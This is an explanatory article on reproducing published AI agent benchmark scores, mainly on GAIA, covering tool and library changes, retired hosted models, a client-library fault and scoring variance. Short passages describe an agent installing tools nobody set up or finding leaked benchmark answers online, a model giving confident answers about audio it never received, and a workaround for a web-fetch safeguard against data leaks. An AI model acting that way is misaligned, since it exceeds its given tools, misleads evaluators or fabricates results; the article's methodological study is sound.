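# Reproducing published agent-framework results: how changes in tools and software versions shift benchmark scores

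## What an agent framework's benchmark score depends on

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. The model reads a task, calls a tool such as web search or a Python interpreter, reads the result, and continues until it has an answer. The agent framework, which many papers call a "scaffold" or "harness", is the software around the model that builds the prompts, runs the tool calls and determines when to stop. Its toolkit consists of its tools and the libraries and outside services they rely on.

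Researchers compare frameworks by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and publishing the share solved, called the reported score. When another team later runs the same system, usually to compare it with its own, the result is called a reproduced baseline. The two numbers often disagree. Chance explains part of the gap, and errors in the original evaluation can explain more. But a score also depends on tools, services and software versions that have little to do with the framework's design. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, identifies tool variability as one of the things that complicate agent evaluation.

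### One question, from prompt to score

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark behind several of the best-documented cases, gives an example task with an Excel file of a fast-food chain's sales. The task is to find the total sales of food, excluding drinks, in dollars with two decimal places.

The evaluation harness, which feeds tasks to the agent and records its runs, passes the question and the file to the framework. The framework then assembles a prompt. GAIA's standard instructions tell the model to end with the words "FINAL ANSWER" and to leave commas and units out of numbers unless the question asks for them. The framework adds its own instructions and a description of each tool. All of this text is in the code, and developers can reword it in a later release without announcing a new method.

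The prompt goes to the model, in this example GPT-4, which responded by asking to run some Python. Often an outside company runs the model and can change or withdraw it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers swap a model's weights without notice and keep the same name. Resellers could also serve differently compressed copies of a model under one name. OpenAI removed a single argument from the interface to two of its models, and several frameworks stopped working.

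The score also depends on the agent's tools. GPT-4's code, which ran on OpenAI's servers, used pandas, a Python library for tables, to open the file and add up the columns for burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream. With an open-source framework, the code runs on whatever the rerunning team has installed, and pandas needs a second library, openpyxl, to open modern Excel files. If a fresh installation lacks openpyxl, the same request from the same model fails. Pinning versions, which means fixing the exact library versions in advance, guards against such failures, but it does not protect against changes in websites or in the search engines and transcription services that some tools rely on. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section of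 OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, which made one agent's score on that section 28 percentage points too low.

The framework turns the tool's output into text and adds it to the conversation. Settings control how much of a long result it keeps, how long it waits and how often it retries, and these settings interact with the network's speed during the run. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, for instance, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) cut off each query at 120 seconds and counted a timeout as a wrong answer. If the tool fails, the text added to the conversation is an error message, and the model may then find another route or guess. The run can still end in an answer, so a broken tool often shows up in the results as an ordinary mistake.

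Last, the grader compares the model's answer with the reference. GPT-4 answered "$89706.00" and the reference had no dollar sign, but the grader accepted the answer because it normalises numbers before comparing them. Some teams use a language model as the grader instead, which can give the same answer a different score.

Mustahsan and colleagues compress the whole chain into one line:

$$\text{EvalScore}_i(t) = f(\text{Task}_i, \text{Agent}, \text{Env}, \text{Scorer})$$

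Here *i* is the question and *t* is the run. "Agent" means the model and its tools, and "Env" means every outside service. By their account, evaluations rarely or never measure how much variation the agent, the environment and the harness each contribute.

### GAIA

GAIA has 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, each with one short answer that a program can check. One of the easier questions asks for the enrolment count of a clinical trial on *H. pylori* in acne patients, as listed on a US government website (the answer is 90). Some questions come with a spreadsheet, a PDF, an image or an audio recording, and the annotators who wrote and checked the questions listed a speech-to-text tool among their tools. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. Level 2 questions need several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions have no limit on either.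 In 2023 the human annotators scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%.

GAIA deliberately prescribes no toolkit, in order to test assistants on the real world rather than on their command of particular interfaces. Each framework therefore supplies its own tools, and these account for part of what is being compared when two frameworks' scores are set side by side. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), for example, uses five tools, for searching Google, extracting web pages, running code, analysing images and parsing audio.

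Zhu and colleagues mark GAIA down because it specifies neither tool versions nor rate limits and has no reference harness. They do credit it with an environment that stays the same over time, which seems to conflict with the expectation of Mialon and colleagues, who introduced GAIA, that it will decay as web pages disappear. Mialon and colleagues also had trouble with their own GPT-4 baseline. Plugins kept changing or disappearing from the store, so they described the score as an estimate of GPT-4's potential rather than an easily reproducible result. In one run they print, GPT-4 worked out the colours of the parachute at the end of *Goldfinger* using a browsing plugin that OpenAI later removed, but it did not manage this with the replacement plugin.

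Most framework papers report on the public validation set, which has 165 questions (53 at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3). The 2023 paper gives the total as 166. The answers to the remaining questions, the test set, are private, and *SCOPE* (2025) gives this as its reason for using the validation set. A team can score its own validation runs and see which questions failed, but it has to submit its test answers to the official leaderboard. Some papers use a smaller set. *ReThinker* (2026) reports on 103 text-only validation questions (39, 52 and 12 by level), where a fault in an audio tool would probably have little or no effect on the score.

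Public answers make a validation score weaker evidence of an agent's ability. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) points out that a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks. An agent with web search may also find the answers online. Hugging Face's *GAIA dataset* page asks users not to repost the data in a form that web crawlers can read, but copies exist. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) estimates the effect on an enterprise agent called Leni by searching every stored run for the addresses of known copies of GAIA material. Counting each flagged correct run as a failure lowered Leni's score from 124 correct answers to 117, or from 75.2% to 70.9%. The 70.9% figure is a lower bound, since an agent can open such a page and still work out the answer itself.

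Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* has stopped accepting validation results, which its maintainers describe as "no longer informative". The top score on the test set was 93.36% in June 2026. The validation set is still the practical choice for checking a published framework, because the reported score is usually a validation score.

### Percentage points and pass@1

Differences between scores are normally given in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 44% is a gain of four points, although the relative gain is 10%. On the GAIA validation set, one question is worth 0.6 points of the overall score, 1.9 points of the Level 1 score and 3.8 points of the Level 3 score. A few questions with attached recordings can therefore change the overall score.

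Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved when each task gets one counted attempt. Pass@*k* counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. To estimate it, a team runs a task *r* times and counts the successes, *s*. The chance that *k* of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{r-s}{k} \Big/ \binom{r}{k}$$

and pass@*k* is the average of that figure over all the tasks. For *k* = 1 it is just the average share of successful runs. The choice matters a great deal. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured one coding agent at 34.4% on pass@1 and 52.9% on pass@5. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on GAIA, uses the more generous measure as its main metric. Mixtures also occur. The company behind Leni had earlier published 77.6%, and the later re-grading found that the Level 1 part of that figure took the best of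 three attempts while Level 2 was a true single attempt.

Even a proper pass@1 score varies between runs of the same setup. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, for a total of 60,000 attempts at individual issues. The best and worst runs of a single configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output deterministic, did not remove this variation.

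How much drift should a rerun expect from chance? Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of a score over *n* questions and *T* runs per question into two terms:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

The first term reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second reflects how much the agent's results vary on the same question. A rerun uses the same questions, so only the second term applies. The 95% confidence interval for Leni's 75.2%, from 68.0% to 81.1%, accounts for both terms, so a reproduced baseline could fall inside it and still be too low for chance to explain.

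Leni's four complete runs on Level 1 solved 44, 43, 43 and 43 of the 53 questions, although five questions changed outcome between the two closest runs. In two further runs, infrastructure failures left three or four questions unanswered. Those questions account for six to eight points of the Level 1 score, while the complete runs differed by only two points.

### Three meanings of "reproduce"

Papers use "reproduce" to mean different things. A team may rerun the original code, ideally with the same model and library versions. It may write new code from the paper's description of the method. Or it may copy the score from the original paper, or from a third paper, into its own results table.

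A rerun that scores below the published result has a fairly short list of possible causes: the installation, the hosted services, the grader, chance, or an error in the original evaluation. In a rebuild, any detail that the paper left out and the new team had to guess could also be the cause, so a low score is weaker evidence about the original claim. Copying earlier results checks nothing and carries over their conditions unnoticed. Something similar happened with LDB, a framework that debugs code. Its paper used ready-made programs from the public repository of another framework, Reflexion, and attributed them to GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 had written them.

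In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the standard that a paper's accompanying code and data should be enough to reproduce its results.

### The complaint of 2024, and what came after

*AI Agents That Matter*, from a group at Princeton University, argued that agent evaluations generally fail this test. The group reran three published frameworks on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each framework writes code, runs it against example tests and revises it. The table gives results for two of them and for GPT-4 without a framework, which the LDB paper had used as a baseline.

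| System | Reported score (%) | Mean of five reruns (%) | Range of reruns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS (GPT-4) | 94.4 | 88.0 | 82.3–91.5 |
| LATS (GPT-3.5) | 83.8 | 80.4 | 78.7–83.5 |
| LDB (GPT-4, GPT-3.5) | 89.6 | 91.0 | 89.0–92.1 |
| LDB (Reflexion, GPT-3.5) | 95.1 | 88.9 | 86.6–91.5 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 82.9 | 80.2 | 78.7–82.9 |
| GPT-4 alone | 75.0 | 89.6 | 87.8–90.9 |

The most damaging result is in the bottom row. LDB's best version beat plain GPT-4 by 20 points in the reported scores but scored slightly lower than it in the reruns.

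Kapoor and colleagues traced such problems to five causes. First, evaluation scripts assume a design that not every agent has. Second, benchmarks built for plain language models must be altered before agents can use them, and each team alters them differently. Third, runs cost so much that few teams repeat them. Fourth, agents depend on an environment that can interfere with the result. Fifth, the lack of standard code leads to bugs. The LATS evaluation, for example, passed some incorrect solutions. Most of the problems on HumanEval came from such bugs or from altered task sets, and had little to do with ageing software. The environment problem is more relevant here. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, a cloned Reddit site limited how often an agent could post, which affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks for the top-ranked agent.

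The same Princeton group and many collaborators have since built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a shared evaluation harness. To use it, a framework needs to expose only one Python function, and it runs in a separate environment from the benchmark's libraries. The first round took 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, including GAIA, and cost about US$40,000. On its *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Princeton University now treats consistency across repeated runs as something to measure alongside accuracy. In a checklist for benchmark builders, Zhu and colleagues ask them to state tool versions, stop an evaluation when an outside service fails, and freeze the environment at release.

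The UK AI Security Institute maintains another shared harness, Inspect, with a companion package that includes GAIA and its official grader. Shared code removes many differences between teams, but it also changes between versions. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) used Inspect 0.3.217 to compare five models and found that this release could not yet combine Gemini's built-in Google search with the other tools. The study used a locally patched copy, so anyone repeating it on that release also needs the patch.

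## Losing speech transcription on GAIA

Some GAIA questions come with a recording, and an agent can answer them only if it can process the speech. Frameworks usually use a separate tool for this. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives its agents an audio tool that sends the recording and a question about it to a model that accepts sound. Other frameworks convert the speech to text and pass that to the main model.

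Either kind of tool can stop working even if the framework's own code doesn't change. Since the start of 2025, a library has dropped speech transcription from its standard installation, and a company has withdrawn a speech model it hosted.

### An installation that no longer includes audio

MarkItDown is an open-source Microsoft library that converts files into Markdown, a simple text format that language models handle well. An agent framework can use it to convert attachments of many types and add the resulting text to the conversation. The first release listed speech transcription among its features, along with support for PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files.

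Before version 0.1.0, which Microsoft released in 2025, the command `pip install markitdown` also installed the libraries behind these features. According to the MarkItDown release notes, those libraries are now in optional groups, and restoring the old behaviour requires `markitdown[all]`. The notes list this as a breaking change but do not mention audio. According to the installation guide, a plain installation handles web pages, plain text, Jupyter notebooks, EPUB books, ZIP archives and basic image metadata. Transcription needs the "audio-transcription" group, which adds pydub and SpeechRecognition. It also needs FFmpeg, a separate audio program that users have to install themselves.

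A team can therefore follow a framework's original instructions exactly and end up without speech transcription. The framework's developers may not notice, because pip, Python's standard installer, does not remove old libraries when a package stops requiring them. Transcription would still work on their machines after the upgrade but would be missing on a new machine. Pinning MarkItDown to an earlier version would avoid the problem, as would using its official Docker image (a ready-made environment), which includes all the optional groups.

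The missing libraries may not cause a visible error. When converting a PDF without the PDF group, MarkItDown stops and prints the command that would install it. Its audio transcription function raises a similar error, but the audio converter that calls the function discards the error and returns at most the recording's metadata. The metadata may depend on another optional program, ExifTool, so the output can be empty.

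The documentation's audio example for MarkItDown does not match this behaviour, because it checks for an error that never reaches the caller. A better check is to look for the "Audio Transcript" heading that the converter adds when transcription succeeds. The documentation also includes a script that lists which optional Python libraries are installed, but it does not check for FFmpeg.

### A model that its host withdrew

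*MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) puts more than 20 multi-agent methods into one codebase and gives them a shared toolkit for GAIA. The toolkit's audio tool sends each recording to GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview, an OpenAI model that accepts sound directly. Its video tool takes 28 evenly spaced frames, transcribes the soundtrack with OpenAI's Whisper-1, and gives the frames and transcript to a model that can read images.

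OpenAI no longer offers the audio model. Its *Deprecations* page gives 7 May 2026 as the shutdown date for both GPT-4o Audio Preview and the smaller version that MASLab used. But an OpenAI email, copied in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* (2026), gives 23 July for the December 2024 versions of the same two models, so a framework that named one of those versions may have kept its audio tool until then.

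Installing the original library versions cannot restore the model, because it ran on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for models with "preview" in the name. Developers had longer in this case, because OpenAI gave notice in September 2025.

Other parts of MASLab's GAIA setup will also become unavailable. The table lists the models Huang and colleagues used, with the shutdown dates OpenAI has announced.

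| Model | Use in MASLab's GAIA test | Shutdown date | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview | Audio tool | 7 May 2026 | gpt-audio-mini |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Main model, image analysis | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| Whisper-1 | Speech in videos | 26 February 2027 | gpt-transcribe or gpt-live-transcribe |

In December 2026, a team can still rerun this test with the original main models and video transcription, but not with the original audio tool. After 14 January, it will lose the main models too, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity, which it sometimes does. OpenAI also plans to shut down gpt-audio-mini, the replacement for the audio model, on 20 January 2027.

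A replacement model may not behave like the original. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell a child's age from their voice. OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview during the study, after the researchers had run it on short scripted recordings of 28 children. They then ran its successor, gpt-audio, on the same recordings.

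The old model had refused to estimate the child's age on 81.0% of attempts. The new one refused on 65.5%. On the other 34.5%, it gave no age, but said it was ready to help and asked for the clip, which it had already been sent. Stewart and colleagues also asked whether the speaker was over 13 and whether they were over 18. The old model refused these questions on 94.0% and 96.4% of attempts at the scripted clips. The new model refused each question on all 924 attempts across all the recordings in this part of the study. The service reported no errors.

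This is limited evidence about GAIA. Guessing a child's age is a sensitive request, and a question about what someone says in a recording would probably cause fewer refusals. The old model's refusals also varied with the material. On a second collection of children's speech, it refused the age question on 0.0% of the longer clips and 6.8% of the shorter ones. Because gpt-audio never described anything it heard, Stewart and colleagues could not rule out that a fault had kept the audio from reaching it. Still, a team that replaced the old model's name with gpt-audio would have had a tool that ran without errors but returned nothing useful.

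### What the agent receives

Suppose a GAIA-style question includes a voicemail about a meeting and asks for the room number. How the transcription tool fails determines what happens next.

If nothing in the framework catches the error, the run crashes without an answer. This is the easiest failure to diagnose, because the log shows where the run stopped. The harness should count the task as unsolved. If the team leaves unfinished runs out of the total instead, the score partly hides the loss. Stewart and colleagues show how much the handling of missing answers can matter. On one set of short clips, GPT-4o's rate of wrongly judging a child to be over 13 was 14.7% if they counted every non-answer as correct and 80.1% if they counted every non-answer as an error.

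A more careful framework catches the error and passes its text to the model. For a retired OpenAI model, the text would probably resemble the error that priyata.kaneria posted on OpenAI's developer forum in 2026, in *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist or you do not have access*. That 404 error, with the code "model_not_found", could equally mean that the model was retired, the name was wrong or the user lacked permission. The first person to reply on the forum asked about permissions. Another worked out that the name was the problem. "gpt-4o-audio" appears on OpenAI's list of models due to close in January 2027, but the real models apparently all had "preview" in their names. An agent has even less information than the forum users had. It may repeat the call several times, which cannot work, or look for another route.

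One such route is for the agent to try to transcribe the voicemail with code, using a speech recogniser that is already on the machine or that it can download. This looks difficult in AORCHESTRA, where the code tool stops after ten seconds by default and agents can reach the web only through search and page-reading tools. In a less restricted environment, an agent that sees MarkItDown's error message could run the installation command it contains. The agent would then solve the task in the rerun with a toolkit that neither team had set up.

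The agent can also search for the missing information, but this helps only if the same information is online. Ruan and colleagues show a GAIA run in which the problem was with images. The task was to count how many of twelve Chinese zodiac figures in an exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art had a visible hand. The orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work and delegates it, noted tool failures and API errors in the early attempts and kept sending sub-agents back to inspect the figures. On its tenth attempt, the last the settings allowed, it relied largely on a written description that said only the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and answered 11.

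Unlike museum collections, a voicemail recorded for a benchmark has no published description, so the room number is most likely to appear online in a leaked copy of the benchmark's answers. An agent that searches the web because its audio tool is broken might therefore get the task right by finding the leaked answer, and its score would not drop.

Empty text is harder to spot than an error message. With the MarkItDown fault, the model receives a result that looks like a successful conversion but contains no transcribed speech. It may try another tool, treat the recording as silent, or guess a room number. If it guesses wrong, the log shows only a normal tool call followed by a wrong answer.

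A framework can also check its installation at the start and leave the audio tool off the list it gives the model. The agent then wastes no steps on a tool that cannot work, but it still needs another way to get the room number. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* describes a test in which sub-agents lost tools during a run and could ask the orchestrator for help at any point. It reports that they recovered in 92% of cases, with a mean delay of 1.67 steps. However, the orchestrator in this framework can change a sub-agent's tools while the sub-agent works. If the whole installation lacks transcription, the orchestrator has no audio tool to hand back, and recovery would presumably be much rarer.

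Finally, a tool can return a confident answer about audio it never received. This happened to Stewart and colleagues with a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Version 0.4.0 of Google's client library encoded each recording twice, so the model received an unreadable string of characters. It still gave well-formed age estimates on 70 of 84 attempts. The mean estimate was 36.8 years, for children whose mean age was 7.4. For one seven-year-old, the estimate was 48 with the faulty version and 7 with version 2.0.0.

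The researchers spent months testing other explanations, such as background noise and sample rates. Those experiments could not have found the fault because they all sent their audio through the same library. Capturing the data as it left the machine proved the fault. The faulty request for that seven-year-old's recording had 472,080 characters and the correct one had 354,060, a ratio of exactly four to three, which is what one extra round of this encoding produces. In a GAIA run, a fault like this could give the main model a plausible but wrong room number, with no sign of an error.

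### The most that transcription can explain

In each of these cases the agent loses at most the task in front of it, which makes it possible to put a limit on the damage. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the original run solved task $i$ and 0 if it did not, and let $y'_i$ be the same for the rerun. The loss in the overall validation score is

$$L = \frac{1}{165}\sum_{i=1}^{165}(y_i - y'_i)$$

Now let $A$ be the set of tasks that need transcription, and let $k$ be the number of tasks in it. If nothing else changes between the runs, they agree on every task outside $A$, and those terms are all zero. Each term that remains is at most 1, which happens when the original run solved the task and the rerun did not. So

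$$L = \frac{1}{165}\sum_{i \in A}(y_i - y'_i) \le \frac{k}{165}$$

Each task that needs transcription can therefore lower the score by at most 0.61 percentage points. The actual loss is smaller if the original agent failed some of these tasks, or if the rerun agent finds a workaround or guesses correctly. A team that has the original per-task results can tighten the limit by replacing $k$ with the number of these tasks that the original run solved.

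The value of $k$ should come from GAIA's own records. Each record names any attached file, so a first count is the number of validation questions with an audio attachment, such as an .mp3 or .wav file. The annotators' notes on the tools they used can help check this count.

Videos need a separate count, because a single count of "tasks with speech" would be too high for some faults. A search by file type will miss questions that link to an online video and have no attachment, and some video questions may depend only on the pictures. The speech in a video also often goes through a different component. When OpenAI shut down MASLab's audio model, the video tool could still use Whisper-1. MarkItDown handles the soundtrack of an .mp4 file with its audio libraries but has a separate optional dependency group for YouTube transcripts.

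Suppose a framework has a reported score of 99 out of 165 (60.0%), and another team reruns it on a new installation without transcription and gets 91 (55.2%). If $k$ is 3, lost transcription can explain at most 3 of the 8 lost tasks, or 1.8 of the 4.8 percentage points. At least 5 tasks, worth 3.0 points, need another explanation. If the original run had solved only 2 of the 3 audio tasks, lost transcription could explain at most 2 of the lost tasks, and at least 6 would need another explanation.

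Chance might explain the remaining 3.0 points. That difference is within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues found between repeated runs of a single setup, although on a different benchmark, so it alone does not indicate a second fault. The loss of eight tasks is also a net figure. The rerun might have failed twelve tasks that the original solved and solved four that the original failed, but only the results for each task would show this.

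With repeated runs, a team can estimate the expected loss as well as its upper limit. If the original agent solves each of the three audio tasks 80% of the time, and the agent without transcription solves each 10% of the time, the expected loss is 3 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 2.1 tasks, or 1.3 points. These rates are invented, and a team would have to measure its own.

Published comparisons can be as close as three tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash, the framework in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* scored 78.2% on GAIA and AORCHESTRA scored 76.4% in the same paper's tests, a difference of three tasks. There is no indication that a broken audio tool affected either score, but if $k$ were 3, losing transcription could in principle have erased the lead. Losing three tasks could not have erased the 13.9-point (23-task) lead that Ruan and colleagues report for AORCHESTRA over OpenHands, another agent framework,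 with the same model.

### When the loss spreads to other tasks

The limit of $k/165$ holds only if nothing else changes, and the MarkItDown change violates that condition. A plain installation loses PDF, Word, PowerPoint and Excel support along with transcription, and GAIA includes questions with spreadsheets and PDFs. The agent may still solve some of those tasks by opening the file with its own code, but a team that finds this fault should count every task that depends on a missing format, not just the ones with recordings. The same release changed how custom converters receive files, so a framework with its own audio converter could break in a different way.

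An agent may also call the audio tool on tasks that do not require it, for instance to transcribe a podcast when a web page gives the same fact. If the tool is broken, the agent can use its remaining steps on retries and never reach the page. MASLab allows 12 turns per task, so three failed calls take a quarter of them. Huang and colleagues attribute 45.0% of the failures of one framework, OWL-Roleplaying, to tool errors of all kinds, so this is a real concern. When agents make these unnecessary calls, $k$ is too low. A better number is the count of tasks on which the original agent called the audio tool, which a team can get from the original logs if they are available.

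Losing speech transcription can also affect tasks that don't involve sound. One unhandled crash can stop a whole batch, and repeated timeouts can use up a time or spending limit that later tasks share.

Removing the transcription tool also removes its description from the prompt for all 165 tasks, so the model may start some of them differently, even where audio is irrelevant. Adding a replacement tool with a new description could have the same effect. Either change could raise or lower the score, and it is hard to predict which.

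The only reliable way to find out is to run the framework with and without its audio tool, several times each and close together in time, with everything else fixed. If scores on the tasks outside $A$ differ no more between the two versions than between repeats of one version, the limit is probably correct. It is too late to do this for MASLab with the original audio model. A team could still measure how much a newer audio tool adds to the framework's scores, but not how much the original one added to the scores that Huang and colleagues published in 2025.

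## A client library that could not read a tool's error code

A fault in a web tool can end runs across the whole GAIA benchmark, whereas a broken audio tool affects only a few questions. If only some of the frameworks in a comparison use the faulty web tool, the fault also changes the differences between their scores. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Jason Starace compared three agent frameworks in May 2026 and lost 314 runs because Anthropic's client library, which other programs use to call its service, did not recognise a tool's error code. With Claude Opus on Level 2, the gap between the best and worst framework is 14 percentage points if the lost runs count as wrong answers and 28 if they are excluded.

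### The comparison

Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Of the three frameworks, ReAct is the basic agent loop, with no separate planning step. Planner-Actor-Rater gives the same model three roles: a planner writes the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or asks for more work. In the planner-executor framework, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. ReAct was Inspect's standard GAIA agent and kept its tools, which differed from those in the other two frameworks.

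Each of the three frameworks ran with five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (from most to least capable), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The plan was for each pairing of framework and model to attempt each of the 139 validation questions in Levels 1 and 2 three times, for a total of 6,255 runs (3 × 5 × 139 × 3). Of these, 5,907 finished.

All 348 unfinished runs used Claude models. Of these, 314 had the unrecognised error code, 15 triggered Anthropic's content filter, 13 exceeded the model's input limit and 6 failed because of a limit on PDF pages. Thirteen of the 15 filtered runs were attempts at one question about the lyrics of a Michael Jackson song.

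### From an error code to a failed run

The fault involved web fetch, a tool on Anthropic's servers that opens a web page or PDF for the model. It developed in several steps:

1. As a run continued, the conversation filled up with web pages. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for the tool, estimates that one research paper in PDF form takes about 125,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), so a few documents can be enough.
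2. To make room, the evaluation harness deleted older tool calls, along with the web addresses in them.
3. The model asked to open a page whose address was no longer in the conversation. Web fetch opens only addresses that already appear there, a rule meant to make it harder to leak private data through invented addresses. The service refused and returned the code "url_not_in_prior_context".
4. Anthropic's service reports such errors inside a response marked as successful, so the client library tried to read the response as usual.
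5. The library checked the code against a fixed list of eight, did not find it, and raised an error of its own.
6. The conversation continued, and the next request sent the malformed result back to Anthropic. The service rejected that request, which ended the run.

The documentation would not have helped much. A copy from June 2026 also lists eight possible codes and omits this one. Another code is "invalid_input" in the documentation but "invalid_tool_input" in the library.

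Starace patched the library by adding the missing code to its list. The patch changed two files because the library keeps a separate copy of the list for beta features. Starace tested the patch on four failed runs from the second attempt. The model received an ordinary tool error, and the runs either continued or stopped with a clear message. Starace then used the patched library for the third attempt.

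However, 242 of the 314 affected runs belong to that third attempt, compared with 67 in the second and 5 in the first. The patch allowed the library to read the refusal, but the model still could not open the page. According to Starace, the agent loop then stopped on the tool error.

The third attempt may have been worse because of a fix for a different problem. Starace's Anthropic credit ran out late in the second attempt, which affected Opus, and again in the third, which affected all the Claude models, so those runs had to start again. By then, Starace had added a rule for reruns to keep conversations within the model's input limit. It cut them to 200,000 tokens by dropping the oldest tool calls first, which also deleted addresses that web fetch needed.

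The records fit this explanation. In the first two attempts, 17 Haiku and Sonnet runs ended with the unrecognised code, and 15 of them had already failed because their conversations were too long. The other 55 affected runs in those attempts all used Opus, the model that lost its credit in the second attempt. Starace does not test this explanation, and timing is another possible one. Anthropic's service started returning the code partway through the study, so later runs would have been more likely to receive it anyway.

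Since web fetch accepts addresses from user messages, a harness could probably avoid the refusals by copying deleted addresses into one.

### Why some gaps grew and another shrank

This fault did not affect the ReAct runs, because ReAct had a separate browser tool. The other two frameworks used Inspect's search tool, which by default sends searches to the model provider's search service (UK AISI, *Standard Tools*). With Claude models, they therefore depended on Anthropic's web tools. Gemini and GPT-5.5 used their own providers' tools and completed every run.

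Starace measured the gap between the best and worst framework for each model and level in three analyses. The main analysis counts affected runs as wrong, the corrected analysis removes them, and a third keeps only questions that every combination of model and framework completed at least once. The table gives the gaps for the Claude models in percentage points.

| Model and level | Affected runs counted as wrong | Affected runs removed | Shared questions only |
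|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Level 1 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Sonnet, Level 1 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Opus, Level 1 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 11.5 |
| Haiku, Level 2 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Sonnet, Level 2 | 9.7 | 22.1 | 10.8 |
| Opus, Level 2 | 14.0 | 27.9 | 13.7 |

Removing the affected runs doubles the Opus gap at Level 2 but nearly eliminates it at Level 1. To see why, let $a$ be a framework's accuracy on its unaffected runs, $q$ the share of its runs that the fault affected, and $b$ the accuracy of ReAct, which had no affected runs. If affected runs count as wrong, the framework's measured accuracy is $a(1-q)$, and its measured lead over ReAct is

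$$a(1-q) - b = (a - b) - aq$$

The fault therefore subtracts $aq$ from the framework's lead, whatever that lead was.

On Level 2, Opus with Planner-Actor-Rater solved 180 of 258 runs, and the fault affected 43. On the 215 unaffected runs, Opus scored 83.7%, about 28 points above ReAct's 55.8%. Counting the affected runs as wrong halves that lead to about 14 points.

On Level 1, Opus with the planner-executor framework lost a similar amount, about 13 points. It solved 112 of 159 runs, and its accuracy was 83.6% when the 25 affected runs are excluded, compared with 83.0% for ReAct. The fault turned this near tie into a deficit of 12.6 points. Because the gap is the highest score minus the lowest, the deficit looks like a large effect of framework choice. Without the affected runs, the lowest score is Planner-Actor-Rater's 80.7%, and the gap is 2.9 points.

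Comparisons change much less when both frameworks have similar numbers of affected runs. On Level 2, Opus had 43 affected runs with Planner-Actor-Rater and 53 with planner-executor. The frameworks differ by 4.3 points if affected runs are counted as wrong and 1.3 points if they are excluded, and neither gap is clearly different from zero.

The choice of analysis also affects the study's conclusions. Starace had predicted that framework choice would matter less for more capable models. On Level 1, removing the affected runs gives gaps of 25, 13 and 3 points for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in the predicted order. Counting those runs as wrong gives 23, 7 and 13, which doesn't fit the prediction because the gap is larger for Opus than for Sonnet. On Level 2, neither analysis supports the prediction. In all three analyses, however, the effect of the framework differs between models, with p below 0.0001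 in each.

The fault also made the systems look more expensive. Sonnet with Planner-Actor-Rater on Level 2 cost $1.20 per correct answer with the affected runs included and $0.97 without them. Its 43 affected runs used about $37 of tokens and produced no correct answers.

### Would the lost runs have succeeded?

Removing the affected runs gives an unbiased estimate only if, without the fault, the agent would have succeeded in them about as often as in its other runs with the same model, framework and level. This is doubtful, because the fault occurred only in runs where the agent relied on web pages and the harness had shortened the conversation.

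The fault was also more common on harder questions. In the six combinations of Claude model and exposed framework, it affected 7.5% of Level 1 runs and 15.6% of Level 2 runs. If it was also more common on the harder questions within each level, removing the affected runs makes the exposed frameworks look too good compared with ReAct, whose score still includes all of its attempts at those questions.

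Starace's test of another hypothesis, that the planner-executor framework would help most on questions with attached documents, gives more direct evidence. For Opus on Level 1, the framework's advantage over ReAct was 14.2 points larger on document questions than on other questions when affected runs counted as wrong. With those runs removed, the difference was −0.2 points. The published figures imply that each framework solved all 18 of its runs on document questions. They also imply that all 25 affected planner-executor runs were on other questions, so the apparent advantage on documents came entirely from those failures.

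Starace notes that accuracy on completed runs was generally similar to or higher than overall accuracy, and takes this as a sign that the failed runs would not have raised the scores. But we can't tell from this comparison how the failed runs would have ended. Both figures divide the same number of correct answers, and the one for completed runs divides by a smaller total, so it can never be lower.

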